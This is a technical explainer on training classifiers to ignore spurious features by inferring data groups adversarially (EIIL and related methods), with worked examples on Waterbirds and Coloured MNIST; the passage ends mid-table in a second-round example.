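# Training models to be invariant across inferred groups: adversarial partitioning of datasets

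## Spurious features, groups and the invariance rule

A classifier is a model that assigns labels to inputs, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. It often learns features that predict the label well in its training examples but badly elsewhere. Invariant learning methods aim to prevent this by comparing several groups of training data and favouring features that predict the label in the same way in every group. Most of these methods need a person to record which group each example belongs to. Adversarial partitioning removes that need by using an algorithm to search for the division of the data on which the current model is least consistent. It then trains the model to be more consistent across that division.

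### A bird classifier that reads the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that has become a standard test for the problem. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and labelled each image either waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird (everything else). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the exact counts:

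| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. For $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $f$ and a loss $\ell$, ERM minimises

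$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Every image counts equally in this average, so the 56 waterbirds on land have very little effect on it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) by ERM until it classified essentially every training image correctly. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% when they weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training set. Its accuracy on the combination where it did worst, known as worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%.

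A model can be perfect in training and still fail like this because looking only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, and a large network can memorise the other 240. Memorising those images does not help it classify a new photograph of a duck in a forest. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes this as the general pattern, in which the model quickly learns a simple rule that covers most examples and memorises the exceptions.

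The problem persists in newer models. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for ERM with early stopping, and 33.4% when they removed the 240 mismatched images from the training set. They also tested three general-purpose vision models with no training on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% on its worst group, even with a prompt to ignore the background, while SAM 3 and CLIP reached 38.0% and 31.5%. SAM 3 and CLIP also had low accuracy on the whole dataset (64.1% and 60.0%), so the background may explain only part of their errors.

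Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and the hospitals also differed in how common pneumonia was.

### Groups and Coloured MNIST

A group here is a part of the training data, such as all images with a water background or all X-rays from one hospital. In the bird example, the background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between groups, or between training and use. The shape of the bird is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every group. Some researchers instead define invariant features as the direct causes of the label. The same features often meet both definitions, though a feature can have a stable relation to the label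 without causing it.

Domain generalisation is the task of performing well on groups that the model never saw in training ("domain" and "environment" are other words for group). Waterbirds is a mild case, since its test set contains the same four combinations of bird and background in different proportions. Coloured MNIST is harsher. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made it from MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, as follows:

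1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the group: 0.2 in one training group, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test group.

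Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, so it predicts the label better than shape does. At test it agrees only 10% of the time. ERM learns to rely on colour, and in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments it scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, much worse than guessing. A model given the same images in grey scored 73.0% at test.

The flipped labels were deliberate, but Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled images, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out. Wrong labels make it harder to find groups automatically, because a model's predictions disagree with the labels on mislabelled images much as they do on images from rare groups.

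*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Coloured MNIST to two input bits, shape and colour, so that the example can be worked through by hand. The label and both bits take the value −1 or +1. The shape bit matches the label 75% of the time in every group. The colour bit matches it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training groups, but only 10% of the time in the test group. ERM on the training groups learns a predictor whose sign always follows the colour bit, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test.

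### The invariance rule

What separates shape from colour in this example is how steady each one is, since colour is the stronger predictor in training. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the features that a model extracts from an input $x$. The invariance rule requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ \text{group } 1\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ \text{group } 2\,]$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both groups, and likewise for every other pair of groups. In words, once you know the features, learning which group the example came from does not change the label you should expect. With two possible labels, the expected label is another way of writing the probability of each one.

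Colour violates the rule because an image in the colour associated with label 1 has that label with probability 0.9 in one training group and 0.8 in the other. Shape satisfies it because a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues started from a different requirement, that one classifier on top of the features be the best possible classifier in every group at once. For the common loss functions, this requirement is equivalent to the rule.

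The rule allows features to be more common in some groups than in others. For example, one group could contain many more 7s than another. An older line of work tries to make the distribution of features match across groups, which can lead a model to discard a good feature just because some groups have more of it.

A model that ignores the image can also satisfy the rule. If $\Phi$ maps every image to the same value, the rule compares only the overall share of each label in the two groups. In Coloured MNIST, each label makes up about half of both groups, so such a model satisfies the rule. On Waterbirds, with the two backgrounds as groups, it would fail, because 1.6% of the birds on land are waterbirds, compared with 85% of those on water. The rule limits which features a model may use but does not make the model predict well, so every practical method combines it with an ordinary loss.

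### Training objectives that use group labels

When each training example comes with a group label, there are several ways to put the idea into practice. It helps to have two concrete predictors to try them on. In the two-bit problem, let the colour predictor output 0.7 times the colour bit, which is the best a colour-only model can do on the pooled training data, and let the shape predictor output 0.5 times the shape bit. With half the squared error as the loss, a hand calculation gives:

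| Group | Loss of the colour predictor | Loss of the shape predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training, colour matches label 90% of the time | 0.185 | 0.375 |
| Training, colour matches label 80% of the time | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Test, colour matches label 10% of the time | 1.305 | 0.375 |

ERM prefers the colour predictor, whose training losses add up to 0.51 against 0.75.

Invariant risk minimisation, in the practical form that Arjovsky and colleagues call IRMv1, adds an invariance penalty to the loss, meaning a term that grows as the model breaks the invariance rule. With $R_g$ for the average loss in group $g$, it minimises

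$$\sum_{g} \Big[ R_g(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\, R_g(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the model's output directly, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down a little would lower the loss in that group. If the outputs are already scaled optimally for the group, the gradient is zero.

For the colour predictor, the gradient is −0.07 in the 90% group, where the model should be more confident, and +0.07 in the 80% group, where it should be less confident. No single scale suits both groups, so the penalty is positive. For the shape predictor, both gradients are zero. In this example, the shape predictor has the lower total loss only if $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty, exceeds about 24, so the result depends heavily on the choice of $\lambda$. IRMv1 also only approximates the full rule, and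 Kamath and colleagues proved that it can miss the invariant feature even in simple two-bit problems.

Risk extrapolation, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), uses a simpler signal. Its variance form, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} R_g(\Phi) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\Phi), \dots, R_m(\Phi)\big).$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ERM, while a very large $\beta$ prioritises equal losses above all else. A model that uses colour does better where colour is more reliable, so its losses differ between groups (0.185 and 0.325 above). Equalising them means giving up colour, which can make the model worse on the group where it was doing best. On the full Coloured MNIST, V-REx scored 68.7% at test and IRMv1 scored 66.9%.

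V-REx works poorly when some groups are harder than others for reasons no model can fix, such as one hospital's scanner producing blurrier images. It doesn't distinguish this from reliance on a spurious feature, and the resulting model may make equally bad predictions for every group. IRMv1 works better in that situation, but V-REx did better than IRMv1 on versions of Coloured MNIST in which the mix of digits or colours also differed between groups.

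Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, has no invariance penalty. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\Phi).$$

GroupDRO guards against any change in the proportions of the training groups, because a mixture of groups can never have a higher loss than the worst group in it. It does not protect against a new group that is not a mixture of the training groups. In the two-bit problem, GroupDRO picks the colour predictor because its worst training loss is 0.325, against 0.375 for the invariant predictor. On the full Coloured MNIST, minimising the worst training loss gave a test accuracy of 22.3% in the *Risk Extrapolation* experiments.

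Waterbirds suits GroupDRO much better, because the rare combinations of bird and background are present in training and need only more weight. GroupDRO uses the four combinations as its groups. The invariance rule instead needs groups that contain both labels, such as all images with a water background, because a group of only waterbirds has the same expected label whatever the features are. But GroupDRO needs strong regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, because once the loss is near zero in every group, there is no worst group left to improve. With a strong penalty on large weights, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, against 21.3% for ERM with the same penalty.

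Other papers report different figures for the same method on the same data. Roder and Schweighofer measured 82.2%, while *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 90.7% from earlier work. A gap of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

There is also reason for caution about the invariance penalties. *Risk Extrapolation* tested them on DomainBed, a suite of domain generalisation benchmarks, and chose settings such as $\lambda$ using only data from the training groups. ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx all scored about 52% on DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST, and they scored similarly to one another on three sets of natural images. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original paper on invariant risk minimisation, now describes the evidence that the method beats ERM as limited.

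### When nobody has labelled the groups

IRMv1, V-REx and GroupDRO all need a group label for every training example, but these labels are often missing, most obviously because of cost. Garg and colleagues describe the annotations that GroupDRO needs as expensive, and Delzer and Bender found that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible. They add that validation data contains so few examples from the rare groups that choosing settings also becomes unreliable.

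Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that privacy is another obstacle, because the relevant group may be a demographic one whose membership nobody can collect. Sometimes the information existed but was discarded. The compilers of MNIST, for example, took handwriting data collected from different writers under different conditions and shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

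The harder problem is that people may not know which groups matter. Even when a medical archive records the scanner, department and hospital for every image, it can be unclear which of these to group the images by. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) note in *ZIN* that the spurious features may be unknown beforehand, in which case annotators cannot label them.

The groups do not have to be exactly right, however. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was the person's sex. To define the groups, they replaced sex with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. GroupDRO still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, against 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. It is therefore reasonable to hope that an approximate partition produced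 by an algorithm could provide much of the benefit of a hand-made one.

A partition assigns each training example to one group (a hard partition) or gives it a probability for each group (a soft one). Adversarial methods choose the partition that makes the model look most inconsistent across groups. For example, suppose a bird classifier uses only the background. If you split Waterbirds into two random halves, the background matches the bird about 95% of the time in each half, so the invariance penalty is close to zero. If you put the 4,555 matching images in one group and the 240 mismatched ones in the other, the background is right for every image in the first group and wrong for every image in the second. The penalty on this classifier is then very large, while the penalty on a model that recognises the bird itself is almost zero.

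Training therefore becomes a contest in which the model minimises what the partition maximises:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{q}\ \Big[\, R(\Phi) + \lambda \, P(\Phi, q) \,\Big].$$

$R(\Phi)$ is the average loss over all examples, $q$ is the partition, and $P(\Phi, q)$ is the model's invariance penalty on that partition. The partition step holds the model fixed and looks for the $q$ that makes the penalty largest. The feature step holds the partition fixed and updates the model to lower its loss and the penalty.

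Published methods implement these steps differently. Lin and colleagues train the partition and the model together, and their penalty measures how much better a classifier fitted to one group alone does than the shared classifier. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature*, alternate between partitioning and training, use the IRMv1 gradient as the penalty and keep every partition they find. Creager and colleagues partition the data once, using a fixed model, then train once on the resulting groups, for which they can use either IRMv1 or GroupDRO.

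The formula does not guarantee that the partition will show the background, rather than the bird, to be unreliable. The maximisation favours any split that makes the current model look unstable, including one that makes a good feature look unreliable. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify which features are spurious, so every method of this kind depends on a further assumption or extra information about the examples.

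## How a partition is inferred from a reference model

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL; Creager et al., 2021) searches for a partition of the dataset once, using a fixed model that has probably learned the spurious feature. Many later methods modify this procedure.

### The steps of EIIL

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM on all the examples.
2. Freeze it and store its output for every training example. The search needs only these outputs and the labels.
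3. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to group 1, starting from random values. Its probability of belonging to group 2 is $1-q_i$.
4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent so that the reference model's invariance penalty rises as far as it can.
5. Turn the probabilities into two hard groups by drawing a group at random for each example, with probability $q_i$ for group 1.
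6. Train a new model from scratch on the two groups, with IRMv1 or GroupDRO.

The penalty in step 4 is a soft version of the one in IRMv1. Write $\tilde\Phi$ for the reference model and $d_i$ for the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the dummy multiplier:

$$d_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

As before, a negative value means that the output should be more confident, and a positive value that it should be less so. The search maximises

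$$C(q) = \Big|\frac1n\sum_i q_i\,d_i\Big| + \Big|\frac1n\sum_i (1-q_i)\,d_i\Big|.$$

Since the reference model is frozen, the $d_i$ are fixed and only the $q_i$ change. There is one $q_i$ per training example, which is few parameters compared with a typical neural network. On Coloured MNIST, Creager and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of ascent, ten times as many as they used to train the reference model. On Waterbirds, the search was a tiny part of the running time, since EIIL took 4.74 hours in total and GroupDRO alone took 4.72 hours.

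### A worked example with 10,000 images

Take 5,000 images from each of the two training groups of Coloured MNIST, mix them and throw the group labels away. Colour agrees with the label in 4,500 images from one group and 4,000 from the other, so in 8,500 altogether. Shape agrees with the label in 7,500. The two agreements are independent, which gives these counts:

| | Shape agrees with label | Shape disagrees | Total |
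|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 6,375 | 2,125 | 8,500 |
| Colour disagrees | 1,125 | 375 | 1,500 |

Each label makes up half of every cell. As before, the labels and colours are coded as −1 and +1, the loss is half the squared error, and the reference model outputs 0.7 times the colour. An image whose colour agrees with its label has $d_i = 0.7^2 - 0.7 = -0.21$, and one whose colour disagrees has $d_i = 0.7^2 + 0.7 = 1.19$. These values sum to zero over the whole dataset, because 8,500 × 0.21 and 1,500 × 1.19 both equal 1,785.

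The positive and negative $d_i$ also cancel within each half of a random split, so a random partition scores about zero. The two groups that came with the dataset score 0.07. A partition that puts the 8,500 images where colour agrees in one group and the 1,500 where it disagrees in the other scores 0.357. No partition can score higher, because $C(q)$ cannot exceed the average absolute value of the $d_i$, and it reaches that limit only when neither group mixes positive and negative values.

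Among red images, which usually have label 1, all 4,250 in the "agrees" group have label 1 and none of the 750 in the "disagrees" group do. Colour is therefore 100% reliable in the first group and 0% reliable in the second. Shape matches the label in 75% of images in both groups (6,375 of 8,500 and 1,125 of 1,500).

The feature step then has every reason to drop colour:

| On the inferred groups | Colour predictor | Shape predictor |
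|---|---|---|
| Loss where colour agrees | 0.045 | 0.375 |
| Loss where colour disagrees | 1.445 | 0.375 |
| IRMv1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 1.46 | 0 |

On the original groups, the shape predictor had a lower total loss than the colour predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 24. On the inferred groups, its total loss is lower even at $\lambda = 0$, at 0.75 against 1.49. This is because IRMv1 adds up the average loss of each group, so the group of 1,500 images counts as much as the group of 8,500. In that equal mixture, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time and so carries no information about it. An experiment by Creager and colleagues on census data suggests that this reweighting also accounts for much of the gain in practice, and that the penalty adds to it. GroupDRO also switches from colour to shape, because the worst group loss is now 0.375 for shape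 and 1.445 for colour.

### What the search looks for

The same reasoning gives a general answer for classifiers with two labels. Suppose the model outputs a score $f_i$, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability $p_i$ of label 1, and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard choice. Then

$$d_i = (p_i - y_i)\,f_i, \qquad y_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

This is negative when the model classifies example $i$ correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. The best possible partition therefore puts the examples the reference model gets right in one group and those it gets wrong in the other. Gradient ascent moves toward this partition but may not reach it.

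EIIL depends on which mistakes the reference model makes. A reference model that uses both colour and shape can still work well if its answer follows the colour whenever the two conflict, because it then misclassifies exactly the images with the "wrong" colour.

The worked example also assumed that colour and shape agree with the label independently of each other. If someone instead colours the digits by their true class, with 90% reliability, and then flips 25% of the labels, a flipped label tends to make colour and shape wrong together. Colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, and shape agrees with it 96% of the time in the "colour agrees" group but only 25% in the other. The partition makes shape look unreliable although the reference model never used it.

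### Proposition 1 and its condition

Creager and colleagues' main theoretical result measures how badly a model breaks the invariance rule by the average gap between the two groups in the expected label, at the same model output $S(x)$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x),\text{group }1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S(x),\text{group }2]\,\Big|.$$

With labels 0 and 1, this lies between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be the spurious feature. Proposition 1 has two halves:

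- If the groups differ in how often $y$ agrees with $z$, a reference model that relies only on $z$ breaks the invariance rule as badly as possible.
- If the reference model relies only on $z$, a partition into the examples with $y = z$ and those with $y \neq z$ breaks the rule as badly as possible.

The proof covers two groups and binary features. It puts the examples with $y=z$ in one group and those with $y\neq z$ in the other. When $z=1$, the expected label is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. When $z=0$, it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The gap is 1 in both cases, so $\Delta = 1$, the maximum. The original Coloured MNIST groups are less extreme, and a colour-based model has a gap of $\tfrac12(|0.1-0.2| + |0.9-0.8|) = 0.1$ on them.

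EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Suppose that the reference model for the 10,000 images relies on shape instead. Its mistakes are the 2,500 images whose shape disagrees with the label, so shape is 100% reliable in one inferred group and 0% in the other, while colour is 85% reliable in both. The feature step then discards shape and keeps colour, which is right only 10% of the time at test. Creager and colleagues produced this failure by reducing the label noise until shape became the better predictor in training. EIIL therefore assumes that the feature ERM prefers is the one to discard, which the training data cannot confirm.

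For a reference model that uses a mixture of features, the proposition gives no guarantee, although the method may still work.

### The binning shortcut and the label split

Creager and colleagues also describe a way to build the partition without gradient ascent. Sort the examples into bins according to the reference model's output, so that all the examples in a bin look roughly the same to the model. Then, inside each bin, put the examples with one label in one group and the examples with the other label in the other group. The expected labels in that bin are now as far apart as they can be, so the partition maximises

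$$\sum_{b} \big(\bar y_{b,1} - \bar y_{b,2}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar y_{b,1}$ and $\bar y_{b,2}$ are the average labels of the two groups in bin $b$. On Coloured MNIST the shortcut reached 69.0% test accuracy, about the same as the 68.4% from gradient ascent.

The trouble is that this criterion does not determine which label should go to which group in each bin. With $k$ bins there are $2^{k-1}$ different partitions that all reach the maximum, or 512 with ten bins. In the Coloured MNIST example the model produces only two outputs, one for red and one for green, so there are two such partitions. One is the useful split by whether colour agrees with the label. The other puts all 5,000 images with label 1 in one group and all 5,000 with label 0 in the other. The table gives the share of images with label 1 in each pair of groups:

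| Partition | Among red images | Among digits 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original groups | 90% and 80% | 75% and 75% |
| Colour agrees or disagrees | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% |
| Label 1 or label 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

When the dataset is split by label, shape appears exactly as unstable as colour. The same is true of every other feature, even a constant one, because the group alone determines the label.

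In practice, a model trained on the label split tends to behave like one trained by ERM. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for both predictors here, since the positive and negative $d_i$ cancel within each label. The ordinary loss therefore determines which predictor is learned, and it is lower for colour (0.255 per group, against 0.375 for shape). *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in an ablation. The method trains a network to infer the groups, with an added term that keeps them from depending on the label. Without that term, the groups split exactly by label, and test accuracy on census data with a reversed spurious correlation fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, close to the 40.7% of ERM.

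Creager and colleagues proved that splitting the examples by label maximises the IRMv1 penalty when each bin contributes its own term. Their algorithm's penalty instead sums the gradients over the whole group first. With this penalty, the label split scores zero for the colour model, so gradient ascent avoids it in this example. When the reference model is very confident, almost all the examples fall into two bins. Creager and colleagues then separate the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong, which also avoids the label split.

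This still fails if the reference model gives every example the same answer, because the examples it gets right are then exactly those with one label. That happened on a large set of online comments, where tuning selected a constant reference model, so EIIL ran GroupDRO with the label as the group.

A milder imbalance also does damage. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) showed that the labels must have the same proportions in every inferred group. EIIL's groups meet this condition on Coloured MNIST but not on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies the other. On MNLI, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Consider a feature that points to the right label 75% of the time, whatever the label and the group. When it points to the first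 label, that label is correct about 90% of the time in one group and 34% in the other, only because the label proportions differ. The invariance rule would therefore reject a useful feature.

Chen and colleagues' remedy weights each example by its label's overall share divided by that label's share in the group. When they deliberately distorted these weights on a version of Coloured MNIST with two spurious features, test accuracy fell from 70.2% to 59.4%. But balancing alone is not sufficient, since it did not improve accuracy when they applied it to EIIL's groups on the sentence pairs.

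### Why an inferred partition can beat the supplied one

In the 2021 experiments on Coloured MNIST, Creager and colleagues used the default IRM settings and averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM with the supplied groups | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL, followed by IRM | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 75.3% | 72.6% |

EIIL did 2.9 points better than IRM, even though IRM had the group labels. The standard deviation across runs was 2.3 points for IRM and 2.7 for EIIL, so this result alone is modest evidence that EIIL is better. There is a convincing explanation for the difference, though. As in the worked example, splitting by colour agreement gives a much stronger contrast than the supplied groups do.

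*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), which studies models trained on one group after another, also found that EIIL's groups could improve on the hand-made ones. The improvement is much larger with GroupDRO, which relies on colour when trained on the hand-made groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 10.1% with the hand-made groups and 69.7% with groups inferred by the paper's own method, which also separates examples according to a model's mistakes.

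Huang and colleagues measured how much accuracy EIIL loses because its partition is imperfect. They used a version of Coloured MNIST with 20% label noise, in which shape is almost as predictive as colour. IRM reached 75.2% on the hardest test set when given the exact split by colour agreement. EIIL, which had to infer the split, reached 63.1%, and ERM reached 21.7%. A partition inferred from a reference model that has partly learned shape gives only some of the benefit of the exact split.

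### Waterbirds and the partly trained reference model

On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues passed the inferred groups to GroupDRO:

| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| EIIL, followed by GroupDRO | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| GroupDRO with the true groups (oracle) | 96.6% | 84.6% |

EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The oracle already had the exact combinations of bird and background, so EIIL could not benefit here from the oracle's groups being badly chosen. EIIL put most of the images with mismatched backgrounds in one inferred group.

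The label proportions happen to be very favourable on this dataset, because a perfect split would give two groups with almost the same share of waterbirds. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the 4,555 images where bird and background match and 23.3% of the 240 where they do not.

To get these results, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one epoch, or one pass through the training images. Longer training made EIIL worse, which follows from the formula for $d_i$. A fully trained network has memorised even the 240 mismatched images, so every $d_i$ is negative. With no positive values to separate from the negative ones, every partition gets the same score $C(q)$, which is tiny because the losses are close to zero. By contrast, an ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues stopped early got only 7.1% of its worst training group right.

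Early stopping helps only if the network learns the background before the bird. Creager and colleagues suspected that it does, and Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, proved a version of the claim. Their proof covers a two-layer network, with inputs that are the sum of an invariant feature, a spurious feature and noise. In the first training steps, the influence of each feature on the output grows in proportion to

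$$\underbrace{(n_{c,s} - n_{c',s})\,\|v_s\|^2}_{\text{spurious feature}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{n_c\,\|v_c\|^2}_{\text{invariant feature}}.$$

Here $n_{c,s}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ with the spurious feature, $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class with that feature, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $\|v\|$ is the magnitude of a feature in the input. For landbirds and land backgrounds, $n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}$ is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442 and $n_c$ is 3,682. These are nearly equal, so the network first relies on the feature with the larger magnitude, and a background fills much more of a photograph than a bird does. Yang and colleagues also proved that, at this stage, a strong spurious feature makes the network's outputs for typical and rare examples differ enough to separate the two groups.

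In theory, the reference model should be taken from early in training, but EIIL is sensitive to exactly how early. Huang and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with a smaller network and chose the settings using validation images without group labels. EIIL reached 68.6% on the worst group, below the 72.8% of ERM. Validation accuracy was also misleading, because it was slightly higher with a reference model trained for 500 steps than with one trained for 100 (95.8% against 94.7%), although EIIL did much worse at test with the longer-trained model. Pezeshki and colleagues report a similar drop for EIIL, from 78.7% when group-labelled validation images are available for tuning to 64.5% when they are not, against 66.4% for ERM. This is a serious practical weakness, because a method for inferring groups is most useful to people who have no group labels.

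Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, partly got around this by using EIIL's partition step for tuning instead of training. They used it to split the validation images into two groups, divided each group by label, and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group. For a given class, the share of rare examples differed between the two inferred groups by 28.7 percentage points on average, compared with 100 for a perfect split. The chosen settings still gave close to the best achievable worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

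EIIL performs better when tuning uses group-labelled validation data. Yang and colleagues measured 83.5% for it on Waterbirds, higher than the original figure. Newer methods using the same type of network and no predefined groups have scored higher still. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 89.0%, and *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 87.8%.

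## Alternating between partition and feature learning

EIIL infers its groups once, from a fixed reference model. Several methods, including some for face recognition and deepfake detection, repeat the search on the newly trained model in case it still relies on an unstable feature. Repeating the search can expose a spurious feature that the first partition missed. But once the model has learned the invariant feature, a new search can also find groups across which that feature appears unstable.

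### The loop

Let $\Phi_0$ be a model that ERM has trained for a while. Round $t$ of the loop consists of a partition step and a feature step:

$$q_t = \arg\max_{q}\ P(\Phi_{t-1}, q), \qquad\quad \Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \big[R(\Phi) + \lambda\,P(\Phi, q_t)\big].$$

The next round starts from the updated model $\Phi_t$.

EIIL stops after one round of partitioning and feature learning. Running more rounds requires choosing which part of the model to base each partition on, and whether to learn features using only the newest partition or the earlier ones as well.

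### Choosing the groups and guessing the groups

In the loop, the model's adversary is the search for a partition. Domain-adversarial training (Ganin et al., 2016) has the same min-max form, but the user supplies the group labels and the adversary is a second network, the discriminator, which predicts an example's group from its features. The main network learns features that make this prediction fail.

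Ganin and colleagues' version compares a pair of groups. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, extended the idea to any number of groups, with the objective

$$\min_{E,\,M}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\gamma \log q_D(g \mid h) \;-\; \log q_M(y \mid h)\,\big].$$

Here the encoder $E$ produces the features $h$, the discriminator $D$ predicts the group $g$ from them, and the predictor $M$ predicts the label $y$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to hide the group. A single backward pass can train all three networks if it flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it to the encoder.

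Xie and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this game amounts to minimising $H(y \mid h) - \gamma H(g \mid h)$, where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains once the features $h$ are known. The ideal features therefore determine the label and contain no information about the group. Features can do both if the group is unrelated to the label. For example, the lighting in a photograph doesn't affect whose face it shows, so features can discard the lighting without losing information about identity. If group and label are related, the two terms conflict and $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between them.

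The conflict can be severe on Waterbirds if the groups are the two backgrounds. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the birds on land backgrounds and 85.2% of those on water. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier built on them must predict "waterbird" for the same share $r$ of images in each. Its error rate is then at least $|r - 0.016|$ on land and at least $|0.852 - r|$ on water. These sum to at least 83.6%, so the two error rates average at least 41.8%. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would satisfy the invariance rule, but its features would be distributed very differently in the two groups, so they would incur a discriminator penalty.

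*Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022), citing Zhao and colleagues (2019), attributes this weakness to the way feature matching ignores how features relate to labels. The partition loop instead penalises changes in that relation, but because it also forms the groups, it can form them badly.

### A second round on the 10,000 images

In the first round of the 10,000-image example, the search splits the images by colour agreement, and the feature step switches from colour to 0.5 times the shape. No combination of colour and shape does better on those two groups.

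Round two freezes the shape predictor. The 7,500 images whose shape agrees with the label now have $d_i = 0.5^2 - 0.5 = -0.25$, and the other 2,500 have $d_i = 0.5^2 + 0.5 = 0.75$. The colour partition from round one scores zero for this model, because shape is 75% reliable in both of its groups. But the search can choose any partition, and it separates the 7,500 images from the 2,500. This partition scores 0.375, slightly higher than the 0.357 of round one.

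Shape is now right for every image in one group and wrong for every image in the other. Colour agrees with the label in exactly 85% of both (6,375 of 7,500 and 2,125 of 2,500). The feature step therefore faces the reverse of its earlier choice:

| On the groups from round two | Colour predictor | Shape predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss where shape agrees | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Loss where shape disagrees | 0.255 | 1.125 |
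| IRMv1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.625 |

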